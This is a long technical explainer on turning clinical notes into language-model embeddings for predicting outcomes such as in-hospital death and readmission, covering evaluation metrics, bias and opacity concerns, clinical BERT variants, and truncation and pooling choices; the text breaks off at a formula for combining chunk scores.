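# Features made from clinical notes with pretrained language models, and their opacity and bias

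## Clinical notes, prediction models and three ways to obtain features

Representational feature generation turns the free text in medical records into numbers that a statistical model can use. A language model is a program that has learned patterns of language from a large collection of text. It converts each note into a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, called an embedding. A second model uses the embedding to estimate the patient's chance of an outcome such as death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or the return of a cancer.

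Embedding a note with a pretrained language model doesn't require a clinician to decide what in the note matters, so the method takes little work to apply to thousands of patients. But then no one has given any single number in the embedding a clinical meaning, and a doctor who sees a high risk score may have no way to check the reason for it. The embedding may also reflect quirks of one hospital's paperwork, or differences in how staff write about different groups of patients, and these may affect the prediction.

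### What a record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital record. Part of it is structured, with diagnosis codes, laboratory values, vital signs and prescriptions each in their own field. The rest is text, such as nursing notes, radiology and pathology reports, and discharge summaries. *Use of unstructured text in prognostic clinical prediction models* (Seinen, Fridgeirsson and colleagues, 2022) states that most of the information in a typical EHR is in this text.

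A code system has entries only for what its designers foresaw. Heart failure has a diagnosis code, but if a patient stopped taking diuretics because the pharmacy is two bus rides away, that will probably be recorded only in a note, if at all. Clinicians also use notes to record doubt, the reasons for a decision, and how the patient looked compared with yesterday. However, notes have no fixed structure or terminology, and they contain sensitive details that make hospitals reluctant to share them.

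How much the extra information helps seems to depend on the outcome. In *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (2020), notes predicted readmission better overall than 767 types of structured variable, but the structured variables were clearly better at predicting death in hospital. One plausible reason is that blood pressure and laboratory values directly measure how ill someone is, whereas readmission depends partly on circumstances at home. In *The added value of text from Dutch general practitioner notes*, models that combined text with structured data did better on average than models with either alone in two of four primary care prediction tasks.

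### What a prediction model does with features

A prognostic model estimates which patients in a defined population will have an outcome within a set period. Its designers must choose when it makes its prediction. The model may use only what staff recorded before that time, and the outcome must occur after it. For example, a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die cannot use the discharge summary, which would reveal the outcome.

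The inputs are features: numbers or categories that describe the patient. Logistic regression, one of the simplest and most common models, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the patient's features and b₁ to bₖ are their weights. During training, software adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known outcomes of past patients as well as possible. The formula accepts only numbers, so a person or a program must first convert the note into values of x.

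Seinen and colleagues reviewed 126 studies of prediction models with text-derived features, covering 145 prediction problems. The outcome was death in 42 of the problems, a new diagnosis in 27 and readmission in 17. The problems included 82 distinct combinations of population, outcome and time period, 58 of which appeared only once. A difference in accuracy between two studies may therefore reflect the prediction problem as much as the method.

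### Three routes from note to feature

A prostate biopsy report might contain this invented sentence: "Left base, lateral core: adenocarcinoma, Gleason 4+3=7, tumour measures 6 mm in a 15 mm core." A core is the thin cylinder of tissue that the biopsy needle removes. Pathologists grade the growth pattern of prostate cancer from 1 to 5, with higher numbers for more aggressive disease. The Gleason score adds the grade of the most common pattern to that of the second most common, so most of this tumour has pattern 4 and the rest has pattern 3.

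The oldest way is for a clinician to read the report and fill in a table. The clinician would enter the grade and divide 6 by 15 to record that tumour occupies 40% of the core. The table may also have a column for the percentage of tumour with pattern 4 or 5. The report doesn't give this figure, but a clinician can infer from "4+3" that it is more than half. These are named features, because each has a stated clinical meaning. The work is slow and requires clinicians, whose time is expensive.

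Clinicians can instead specify the variables and have a language model extract them from the notes. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, Young and colleagues asked a large language model expert-written questions about each patient's record, then trained a simple linear classifier on the answers. For the biopsy sentence, the output would again be a grade and a percentage. The model can answer wrongly, for example by reporting 6 as the percentage if it isn't told to divide, but a clinician can find that error by comparing the table with the report. In a variant of this method, the language model also proposes the variables.

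The remaining way is to have software convert the text into numbers without clinical input. An embedding model would return several hundred numbers for the sentence, perhaps starting with 0.12, −0.48, 0.05. The 40% does not appear among them, though some combination of them may reflect it.

| Route | Who chooses the variables | Who or what reads the note | Output for the biopsy sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
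| Manual recording | Clinician | Clinician | Gleason 4+3; 40% of core; pattern 4 in more than half of the tumour |
| Guided extraction | Clinician | Language model | Gleason 4+3; 40% of core |
| Computed representation | Nobody | Software | 0.12, −0.48, 0.05, … |

Wang and colleagues at Stanford University used the name "representational feature generation" (RFG) for this last route in August 2025, in a comparison of ways to predict the return of prostate cancer from the notes of 147 patients. The practice is older than the name, since the review by Seinen and colleagues, whose search ended in March 2021, already covers word and document embeddings.

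The Stanford group also used the name for more than embeddings. Of the 14 configurations in the first version of their comparison, six counted words and short phrases, either as raw counts or with less weight on terms common across all the notes. The other eight used language models, ranging from BERT, a widely used model Google released in 2018, to commercial embedding services. This difference matters for complaints about opacity because a count of the word "adenocarcinoma", though crude, is something anyone can understand, unlike an embedding. Counts lose that advantage when software compresses them into fewer columns, as the Stanford group did.

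### How researchers score a model

A small example is enough to define the four measures that recur in this field. Suppose a model scores 100 men after treatment for prostate cancer, and the cancer returns within five years in 20 of them. The clinic flags every man whose score is above a chosen threshold.

| | Cancer returned | Cancer did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 20 | 36 |
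| Not flagged | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Both depend on the threshold, and lowering it would catch more recurrences but also raise more false alarms.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it. The example contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the man whose cancer returned has the higher score in 1,360 of them, the AUC is 0.85. A model that guesses at random would have an AUC of 0.5.

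Calibration is how closely the model's risk scores match the observed rate of recurrence. Of the 36 flagged men, 16 (44%) had a recurrence, so the model is well calibrated for this group if it gave them an average risk of 44%. An average of 80% would be a large overestimate. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score from a well-calibrated model would leave the AUC at 0.85, but the model would then underestimate risk by half.

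All four measures can also differ between groups in ways the overall figures don't show. Suppose ten of the 20 recurrences were in Black patients and ten in white patients, and the model flagged seven of the recurrences in Black patients and nine of those in white patients. Overall recall is still 80%, but it is 70% for Black patients and 90% for white patients, a gap of 20 percentage points.

### Three concerns and the works behind them

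Wang and colleagues at Stanford list three concerns about representational features: they are opaque, they may capture spurious correlations, and they may amplify bias. A spurious correlation is a link between text and outcome that holds in the training data but can fail in another hospital, period or group of patients. A model amplifies bias when its output shows a larger group difference than its training data, in the same direction. Wang and colleagues cite four works in support, none of which tested embeddings of clinical notes.

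*Potential Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Gianfrancesco, Tamang and colleagues, 2018), a commentary in a medical journal, addresses opacity most directly. It observes that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is less transparent than a method such as a classification tree. But it also describes a deep learning study of health records in which researchers could identify what had influenced a prediction of death in hospital. One item was "Pleurx", the trade name of a small chest tube. A clinician would recognise that word at once, but could not expect to interpret a single number in an embedding.

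In the opinion article *Predicting the Future*, Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) warn that a model can overfit, learning spurious correlations in its training data that make it look more accurate than it will be in use. They want developers to test every model on patients from other populations or periods whose data were not used to develop it. Their main examples are insurance codes and the pixels of chest X-rays. They mention text only when they remark that much valuable data is in unstructured formats, which need a good deal of preparation before algorithms can use them.

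Gianfrancesco and colleagues also caution that a family meeting in intensive care strongly predicts a patient's death but does not cause it. A model could use this correlation to predict deaths well in a hospital that calls families together mainly when death is near. The correlation would presumably be weaker in a hospital that meets every family on the first day.

Bias gets the most attention in the four works. Gianfrancesco and colleagues explain how it enters the records. For instance, people on low incomes more often receive care at several institutions, so each holds only part of their history. Their article mentions embeddings once, in an example from outside medicine. Word embeddings in web search linked job searches containing "woman" to the arts and humanities, and searches containing "man" to mathematics and engineering. Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022), in *In medicine, how do we machine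 learn anything real?*, survey bias in devices, treatments and encounters with staff. They also cite research on the language of clinical notes, which suggested clinicians may be systematically less inclined to believe Black patients. If so, the bias is already in the text before any language model processes it. Ghassemi and Nsoesie expect algorithms to replicate or worsen such bias, but their article is a perspective and contains no experiment.

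Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the only experiment among the four, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained image classifiers on three public collections totalling 707,626 chest X-rays and measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often a classifier labelled an ill patient as having no finding (one minus the recall for disease of any kind). In the collection from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for female, Black and Hispanic patients, for patients under 20, and for those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. In a collection from a research hospital, the rate was instead highest for men and for people over 80, though the figure for people over 80 was based on few images.

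The classifiers in that study received only images. Text was used only for the labels, which other software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether this software works equally well for all groups, so some of the bias may lie in the labels. The study is good evidence that a medical classifier can fail some groups more than others, but it is indirect evidence about note embeddings, where the input, the model and the likely sources of error are all different. The paper cites a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues that tested more directly for bias in embeddings from clinical text.

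The three concerns, as Wang and colleagues present them, are therefore reasonable extrapolations. Experiments on clinical notes would have to test whether they hold for note embeddings.

### One hospital's notes

Many of those experiments use MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a series of public databases of de-identified patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (Wu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, MIMIC-III, as covering more than forty thousand critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012. MIMIC-IV is a later version, and MIMIC-CXR supplied the Boston X-rays for the underdiagnosis study.

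Hospitals seldom release clinical notes because identifying details are hard to remove. Many studies therefore use the open MIMIC database, which also lets research groups check each other's work on the same patients. Seinen and colleagues reviewed 126 studies covering 145 prediction problems, 47 of which used MIMIC-II or MIMIC-III. They counted only two of the studies as having tested their model on external data.

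Ten studies on MIMIC are therefore far from ten independent confirmations. Their notes share one institution's templates and abbreviations, so a model that exploits local writing habits will also benefit from them when tested on other patients from the same wards. Critical care patients are also sicker than most, and staff monitor them far more closely, so results from their notes may not apply to general practice. Some language models were also trained on MIMIC notes, including Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for clinical text, so testing them on MIMIC may involve text they have already processed.

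Small samples affect comparisons between groups of patients most. In MIMIC-CXR, about 68% of the images with known race come from white patients, 19% from Black patients, 6% from Hispanic patients and 0.3% from Native American patients. A test set of 1,000 patients with that make-up would include about 64 Hispanic patients. If one in ten of them died, recall for Hispanic patients would be calculated from about six deaths, and one missed death would change it by about 16 percentage points.

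## How a language model is pretrained on clinical text

To train most of the language models that turn notes into embeddings, developers first collect a large amount of text, hide some of the words, and adjust the model until it predicts the hidden words well. This stage, called pretraining, needs no labels from clinicians and no patient outcomes, because the text itself contains the right answers.

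### Predicting hidden words

The standard pretraining method comes from *BERT* by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018). Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word such as "patient" is a single token, while a rare one such as "furosemide", a diuretic, is probably split into several. Each token starts with its own list of numbers (768 in BERT-Base, the smaller version). The model adds further numbers for the token's position and for which of two text segments it belongs to.

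A program then picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the last 10% unchanged. The model must predict the original token in all three cases. The program doesn't blank every chosen token because the marker never appears once the model is in use, and blanking them all would make training less like use.

Take the invented sentence "Patient given IV fluids for low blood pressure", with "fluids" hidden. A model that used only the words to the left might give "antibiotics" a probability of 0.35 and "fluids" 0.25. BERT is an encoder, which means that it uses the text on both sides, and "for low blood pressure" makes fluids much more likely. Suppose it gives "fluids" 0.70 and "antibiotics" 0.10. The training loss measures how far such predictions fall short:

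L = −(1/|M|) Σ log p(wᵢ | x̃), summed over the positions i in M

Here M is the set of chosen positions, |M| is the number of positions in M, wᵢ is the original token at position i, and x̃ is the text after masking. With one hidden word, assigning the original token a probability of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. Spreading the probability evenly over all 30,000 tokens would give 10.3. After each batch of text, the training software calculates how every weight in the model affects the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

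BERT is also trained to predict whether one segment of text follows another in the original document. In half of the training pairs the second segment does follow the first, and in the other half it is picked at random. The model makes this prediction from the vector of an extra token at the start of the input. Many later systems use that vector as the embedding of a whole text, although Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

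### How context changes a word's vector

Older methods such as Word2Vec give each word one vector, whatever the sentence. This works badly for clinical abbreviations, because the same one can have different meanings. "RA" can mean room air, as in "sat 95% on RA" (an oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen), or rheumatoid arthritis, as in "RA on methotrexate". BERT starts with the same token vector for both uses, but each layer mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the final vectors differ.

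The mechanism is called attention. From each token's current vector the model computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "RA" with the key of every token in the text, including "RA" itself, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. The new vector for "RA" is the average of all the values under those weights. For a whole text at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

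Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is their length, and softmax turns scores into weights. If the scaled scores for the four tokens in "sat 95% on RA" are 2, 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20, so over half of the new vector for "RA" comes from "sat". In the other phrase, "methotrexate" could similarly shift the vector for "RA", but in a different direction. BERT-Base has 12 of these attention mechanisms in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. The two uses of "RA" separate during training, without a list of abbreviations, because telling them apart helps to predict the hidden words nearby.

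### The two ClinicalBERT models

BERT was originally trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, which contain little clinical detail such as oxygen saturations on room air. In 2019 two groups separately continued its training on notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care database, and both named the result ClinicalBERT. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) describes one model, and *ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath), which appeared at a workshop in 2020, describes the other.

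| | Alsentzer and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | BERT-Base, or BioBERT (BERT trained further on biomedical articles) | BERT-Base |
| Notes from MIMIC-III | About 2 million of all types, or discharge summaries only | Discharge summaries for the readmission experiments |
| Longest input in training | 128 tokens | 128 tokens, then 512 |
| Training steps | 150,000 | 100,000 at each length |
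| Main tests | Inference between sentences, finding clinical terms, de-identification | Predicting hidden words, similarity of medical terms, readmission |

Alsentzer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on five language tasks, none of which involved predicting a patient's outcome. In MedNLI, the model classifies whether one statement about a patient follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two tasks involve marking clinical concepts or events in text, and the other two involve finding names, dates and other identifying details for de-identification. The scores are accuracy for MedNLI and F1 for the rest. F1 is high only if the model finds most of the true items and most of what it marks is correct.

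| Model | MedNLI | Concepts (2010) | Events (2012) | De-identification (2006) | De-identification (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6 | 83.5 | 75.9 | 93.9 | 92.8 |
| BioBERT | 80.8 | 86.5 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| BERT + all notes | 80.8 | 86.4 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| BioBERT + all notes | 82.7 | 87.2 | 78.9 | 94.7 | 92.5 |

Further pretraining on clinical notes raised BioBERT's score by about two points on MedNLI and by less than one on concept extraction, but made no difference on event extraction. It gave no gain on de-identification, and plain BERT lost 2.4 points on the 2006 task after the same training. Alsentzer and colleagues attribute this to the way MIMIC hides identities. Its curators replaced real names and dates with placeholders, whereas the test notes contain realistic invented ones, so the model had adapted to text where placeholders always replace names.

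Huang and colleagues tested how well their model, ClinicalBERT, predicted hidden words in MIMIC-III notes. It got 85.7% right, compared with 49.5% for BERT. The similarity of its embeddings for 30 pairs of medical terms also correlated more strongly with physicians' ratings than Word2Vec's did (0.67 against 0.55). The gain in predicting readmission from discharge summaries was far smaller. After fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.714 for ClinicalBERT and 0.692 for BERT, a difference about as large as the standard deviation across the five test runs.

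Both models are now old and there are better choices for new work, but Alsentzer and colleagues' version remains in use. Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025), in *Clinical ModernBERT*, say it has long been the de facto standard, and *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025) encodes notes with it.

### Larger encoders and longer inputs

GatorTron, from the University of Florida, is the same kind of model on a much larger scale. In *A large language model for electronic health records*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained it from scratch on over 90 billion words, including more than 82 billion from the notes of about 2.5 million patients. The largest version has 8.9 billion weights, compared with 110 million in BERT-Base. It is trained to predict masked tokens and whether two consecutive segments are in the right order.

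The largest GatorTron scored 90.2% on MedNLI, compared with 82.7% for Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT. Model size seems to have mattered more than the amount of training text, at least in this range, since the smallest GatorTron scored 86.4% when trained on a quarter of the text and 86.7% when trained on all of it. Improvements were modest on easier tasks such as finding clinical concepts. Even the largest version accepts only 512 tokens at a time, which is shorter than many discharge summaries.

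Several encoders from 2025 and 2026 remove most of that limit by building on ModernBERT, a general encoder from 2024 that accepts 8,192 tokens. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) developed BioClinical ModernBERT by continuing ModernBERT's training on 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical text and 2.8 billion tokens from 20 clinical datasets. Counting repeats, the first of its two training phases covered 160.5 billion tokens, while Alsentzer and colleagues' main run covered at most about 0.6 billion (150,000 steps of 32 sequences, each up to 128 tokens long).

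The clearest gain was in labelling long MIMIC notes with 14 patient characteristics. Alsentzer and colleagues' model had an F1 of 25.8, ModernBERT without clinical training had 48.4, and the base version of BioClinical ModernBERT had 58.1. So more of the improvement came from using a newer general model with a longer input than from training on clinical text. On a task with single sentences from chest X-ray reports, the old and new clinical models both scored about 95.

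Sounack and colleagues also revisited de-identification. Some of their datasets contain realistic substitute names, and their base model scored 82.7 on a de-identification task, compared with 74.2 for Alsentzer and colleagues' model. They take this as support for the placeholder explanation. Placeholders probably don't explain the whole difference, though, because Clinical-Longformer, whose clinical training text was all from MIMIC-III, scored 82.3. Using more datasets also added little diversity, since MIMIC still supplied over 95% of Sounack and colleagues' clinical text.

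Other recent encoders differ in what they are trained to predict. Lee and colleagues trained Clinical ModernBERT on 13 billion tokens of article abstracts, MIMIC-IV notes and descriptions of medical codes, and focused the masking on medical terms such as drug names. For ModernBERT-bio, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) first trained the encoder to predict each next word from the words before it, then returned to masking. Next-word prediction provides a training signal at every position, compared with only 15 to 30% of positions for masking. The next-word phase raised the average score on 11 English tasks from 77.7 to 78.0 for the base model and from 77.9 to 78.7 for the large one. BioClinical ModernBERT's base version averaged 77.0 on the same tasks. There are also new models for other languages, such as the French DoctoBERT and DoctoModernBERT from *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026).

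### Decoders

A decoder predicts each token from the tokens before it. Chatbots are decoders, and most of the investment in language models since about 2020 has gone into decoders. Developers have trained some clinical decoders from scratch and made others by training general models further. *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* introduced GatorTronGPT, which has up to 20 billion weights and was trained from scratch on 82 billion words of clinical text and 195 billion words of general English. Me-LLaMA is Meta's Llama 2 trained further on 129 billion tokens, including biomedical and clinical text.

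Clinical models are not obviously better than general ones. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared GatorTron, Me-LLaMA and the general model Llama 3.1 on working out the order of events in discharge summaries. Llama 3.1 did best, even though it has 8 billion weights and Me-LLaMA has 13 billion. The GatorTron encoders did better only when both the training data and the number of adjustable weights were very limited. However, Me-LLaMA is built on Llama 2, which is older than Llama 3.1 and was trained on far less text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clinical pretraining.

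In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Lang1 on next-word prediction. They used 627 billion tokens of web text and 80 billion tokens of notes from NYU Langone Health, the New York hospital system that developed the earlier encoder NYUTron. They tested Lang1 repeatedly during pretraining. Its answers to reading comprehension questions improved steadily, but its AUC stayed near or below 0.5 throughout when they asked it to predict readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, other illnesses or refusal of an insurance claim.

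For readmission, fine-tuning on patients with known outcomes raised the AUC of the version with one billion weights from 0.48 to 0.77. A model that began fine-tuning from random weights ended about 7 percentage points lower, so pretraining still helped. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction alone does not teach a model to connect notes with outcomes. But their test required the model to answer a question directly, and a separate predictor trained on its embeddings might have found useful information that the answers did not reflect.

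### Embedding models trained by contrast

Neither hidden-word nor next-word prediction directly trains a single vector to represent a whole text. Contrastive learning does. The training data are pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and the model has to give the two members of a pair similar vectors. A common loss, InfoNCE, is

L = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(a, bⱼ)/τ) ]

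where a and b are the vectors of a pair, the bⱼ are b and the vectors of the other candidates, and s is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose a is "heart attack in 2015" and b is "history of myocardial infarction", with a similarity of 0.8. Two other texts in the batch, about diabetes and a broken wrist, have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. With τ = 0.2, the true partner's share is 90% and the loss is 0.11. The other texts in a batch serve as wrong answers at no extra cost, which is why, as *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) notes in work on Persian search, large batches are especially valuable.

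Developers can also convert a decoder into a text encoder. LLM2Vec, one such method, first lets every token use context on both sides, then trains the model to predict masked tokens, and finally applies contrastive learning.

The people who select the training pairs decide which texts the model learns to treat as similar. According to *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025), the E5 models learned from billions of general text pairs, while NoteContrast matches clinical notes with diagnosis codes. Matching notes with codes should give notes that share codes similar embeddings, even if their wording differs. Young (2025) trained ten models on pairs from cardiology textbooks and found that encoders separated cardiology concepts better than larger decoders.

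*Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search* (2024) found that general models matched short clinical descriptions better than clinical models did. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that, after fine-tuning, clinical models beat general ones that had used similar computing power. Both results may well be right, because matching short descriptions and interpreting a full note are different tasks.

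### Models of medical codes

Another family of transformers (networks built on attention) uses the structured part of the record instead of notes. BEHRT and Med-BERT apply BERT's method to medical codes in time order, predicting hidden codes from the rest of the patient's history. Later models such as CLMBR-T-Base, which was trained on 2.57 million patient records at Stanford, predict the next code. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (2023) counted over 80 models trained on patient records, including both code and text models.

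For one hospital stay, a code model's input might be the sequence heart failure, furosemide, chest X-ray, low sodium. This leaves out the doubts and circumstances that a note can record. It also leaves out the writer's style, but it still depends on which tests staff ordered and which diagnoses they coded.

Code models can't process codes outside their vocabulary. In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) replaced the codes in patients' records with plain descriptions and passed the text to general embedding models. They then trained a logistic regression on the vectors for each of 15 prediction tasks. On Stanford patients, the code model CLMBR-T-Base had an average AUC of 0.769, compared with 0.755 for the best general model, GTE-Qwen2-7B. Joining the two sets of vectors raised the AUC to 0.786, so each set seems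 to contain information the other lacks. On UK patients, the general model scored higher, at 0.736 compared with 0.709 for CLMBR-T-Base, whose vocabulary did not cover many of the British codes.

Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT averaged 0.707 on the Stanford tasks, barely above plain BERT's 0.692. The inputs were lists of descriptions, though, so these scores are little evidence of how well ClinicalBERT represents real notes. Newer systems combine text models with code models. *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026) adds notes to a code model through a frozen text encoder, compressing the encoder's output into eight vectors.

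### What the training objective rewards

The masked-token loss does not weight tokens by medical importance, so a hidden "pressure" after "blood" counts as much as a hidden diagnosis. The same headings and stock phrases also recur thousands of times across discharge summaries, and a model can reduce its loss considerably by reproducing them. Huang and colleagues' model predicted 85.7% of hidden tokens correctly. Its advantage over BERT presumably came partly from knowledge of medical language and partly from familiarity with one hospital's format, but the score does not separate the two.

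MIMIC's placeholders are a clear example of the problem, because they are a by-product of how the database's curators protected privacy, yet are so regular that predicting them lowers the loss. Other regularities come from the staff. Wu and colleagues point out that institutional culture, billing practices and individual style all shape clinical notes. Masking more drug names, as Lee and colleagues did, shifts the emphasis towards medicine, but the model is still trained to predict the drug that the clinician wrote down, whether or not it was the right treatment.

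If clinicians write "noncompliant" more often about one group of patients than another, training lowers the loss by making the model give that word a higher probability in notes about that group. The loss is the same whether those patients missed more of their treatment or staff were quicker to say they had.

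## From a long note to a vector and a risk score

An encoder such as BERT produces a vector for each token, but a risk model needs a single fixed-length vector for each patient. Most of the steps in between discard information. As a hypothetical example, a 71-year-old woman is in intensive care with pneumonia. Her notes from the first 48 hours contain 2,000 tokens, and at hour 48 the model must estimate her risk of dying in hospital.

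### Choosing and cleaning the notes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, predicted death in hospital from nurses' and physicians' notes written in the first 48 hours of intensive care. They collected text from the latest note backwards because they expected later notes to be more informative. An earlier cut-off leaves more time to act but gives the model less text. Huang and colleagues predicted readmission with an AUC of 0.71 from discharge summaries and 0.67 from notes written in the first two or three days. But staff may write the summary after the patient has left, when it is too late to reconsider the discharge.

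Developers also exclude records they can't use. In *A Multimodal Transformer*, Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2022) dropped notes without a recorded time and patients without notes. Such exclusions are hard to avoid, but they leave the model's accuracy unknown for patients without notes.

Cleaning the text also loses information. Huang and colleagues put all text in lower case and removed line breaks, so a heading runs into the line below it. Zhang and colleagues replaced every date placeholder with the same token, so the model can't work out how long ago an operation took place. Alsaidi, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification*, deleted duplicate notes, but this kind of filter misses passages that staff copy into a later note.

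### Cutting the text to fit

Many notes exceed BERT's 512-token limit. *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (2026) reports averages of 1,623 tokens for discharge summaries and 752 for physicians' notes. Alsaidi and colleagues report 1,874 for physicians' notes in MIMIC-III. Part of the difference may come from how each group counted tokens.

The simplest solution is to truncate the text. In *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction*, Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025) joined each patient's notes from the first 24 hours and kept only 512 tokens. The same limit would remove almost three quarters of the text about the woman with pneumonia.

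Which part of the note the model reads also matters. *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (Mikkelsen, JMIR Medical Informatics, July 2026) tested this with a search task. BGE-base, a general model trained for search, scored 0.87 with the first 512 tokens of each document and 0.79 with the last 512, where 1 means that the right document always came first. Clinical documents probably state the main complaint and diagnosis early. The end of the record may be more useful for predicting death, because it describes whether the patient is improving.

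Splitting the text into chunks keeps all of it. The woman's notes fill four chunks of up to 512 tokens. The encoder processes each chunk separately, so attention does not cross the boundaries. If one chunk ends in "no" and the next begins with "evidence of sepsis", the second chunk reads like a finding of sepsis. Overlapping the chunks makes this less likely but produces more of them. With an overlap of 128 tokens, her notes fill five.

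Alsaidi and colleagues compared these options on a different task, deciding whether a note belongs to a given patient. BERT had an AUC of 0.96 with overlapping windows and 0.94 with only the first 512 tokens. Longformer, which accepts 4,096 tokens at once, did worse than both. This ranking may not hold for risk prediction, because details that identify a patient help with matching even if they have no bearing on prognosis.

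Newer encoders, including those by Sounack and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, accept up to 8,192 tokens, enough to process all of the woman's notes at once. But many patients' notes are longer. In Alsaidi and colleagues' MIMIC-III sample, the physicians' notes used to represent each patient averaged about 8,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7,400. Developers still have to select or split notes for the longest records, which often belong to the patients who stayed in hospital longest.

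### Pooling the token vectors

For a full chunk, BERT-Base produces 512 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 393,216 numbers. Pooling reduces the 512 vectors to one. The CLS token in the table is the extra token that BERT places at the start of its input.

| Method | What it keeps | Numbers per chunk (BERT-Base) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | The vector of the CLS token | 768 | May be a poor summary without fine-tuning |
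| Mean | The average of all token vectors | 768 | Dilutes short but important statements |
| Last token | The vector of the final token | 768 | Natural for decoders, but has no special role in BERT |
| Joined layers | The CLS vectors of the last four layers, end to end | 3,072 | Gives the predictor four times as many inputs |

The mean is v = (1/T) Σ hₜ, where hₜ is the vector of token t and T is the number of tokens. If a nurse's phrase "family requests comfort care only" takes up six of 512 tokens, it supplies about 1% of the average. Its influence may be larger because attention has already passed some of its content to neighbouring tokens. An alternative, max pooling, keeps the largest value across tokens at each of the vector's 768 positions. This can preserve one strong signal however much routine text the note contains, but it can also preserve an extreme value from one odd token.

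*Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (Cui, Swingle and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these methods in 256 patients with brain injuries, 58 of whom later developed epilepsy. It used Sounack and colleagues' encoder with its weights fixed. The AUC was 0.888 with the mean, 0.866 with the maximum and 0.843 with the CLS token. This order fits the warning by BERT's developers that the CLS vector means little without fine-tuning. But the ranking is uncertain with only 58 cases, because the AUC varied between the five test folds with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

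Zhang and colleagues joined the CLS vectors from four layers, citing evidence from BERT's developers that this works better than many other ways of using a fixed encoder. The layers hold somewhat different information, but joining them gives the predictor 3,072 inputs, so fitting it requires data from more patients.

In a decoder, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole input, but the mean of all the tokens' vectors sometimes works better. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared pooling methods in a Llama model with three billion weights, on two datasets of non-clinical text. The last token did better on one, and the mean did slightly better on the other. In Mikkelsen's search task, E5-Mistral, an embedding model based on a seven-billion-weight decoder, scored 0.32 with the last token and 0.66 with the mean. Mikkelsen also removed the instruction in front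 of the text when switching to the mean, so pooling may explain only part of the improvement.

Large language models also usually give longer vectors. Qwen3's embedding model with eight billion weights produces 4,096 numbers, while EmbeddingGemma, with 300 million weights, produces 768. In Cui and colleagues' comparison of 11 models, the Qwen3 model had an AUC of 0.875 and EmbeddingGemma had 0.890. The difference is again smaller than the variation between folds, but it gives no reason to expect a larger model to help with so few patients.

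A long input can also make pooling worse. Cui and colleagues wrote each record as six short paragraphs, on subjects such as surgery and laboratory tests, and encoded each one separately. When they joined the paragraphs and encoded them as one text, the AUC fell from 0.888 to 0.838. The separate paragraphs produced six vectors rather than one, which may explain much of the difference.

### Combining the chunks

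The woman with pneumonia now has four chunk vectors. Developers can average them, or run the predictor on each chunk and combine the four risk scores. For the second approach, Huang and colleagues proposed a rule that Zhang and colleagues later adopted:

P = (Pmax + Pmean · n/c) / (1 + n/c)

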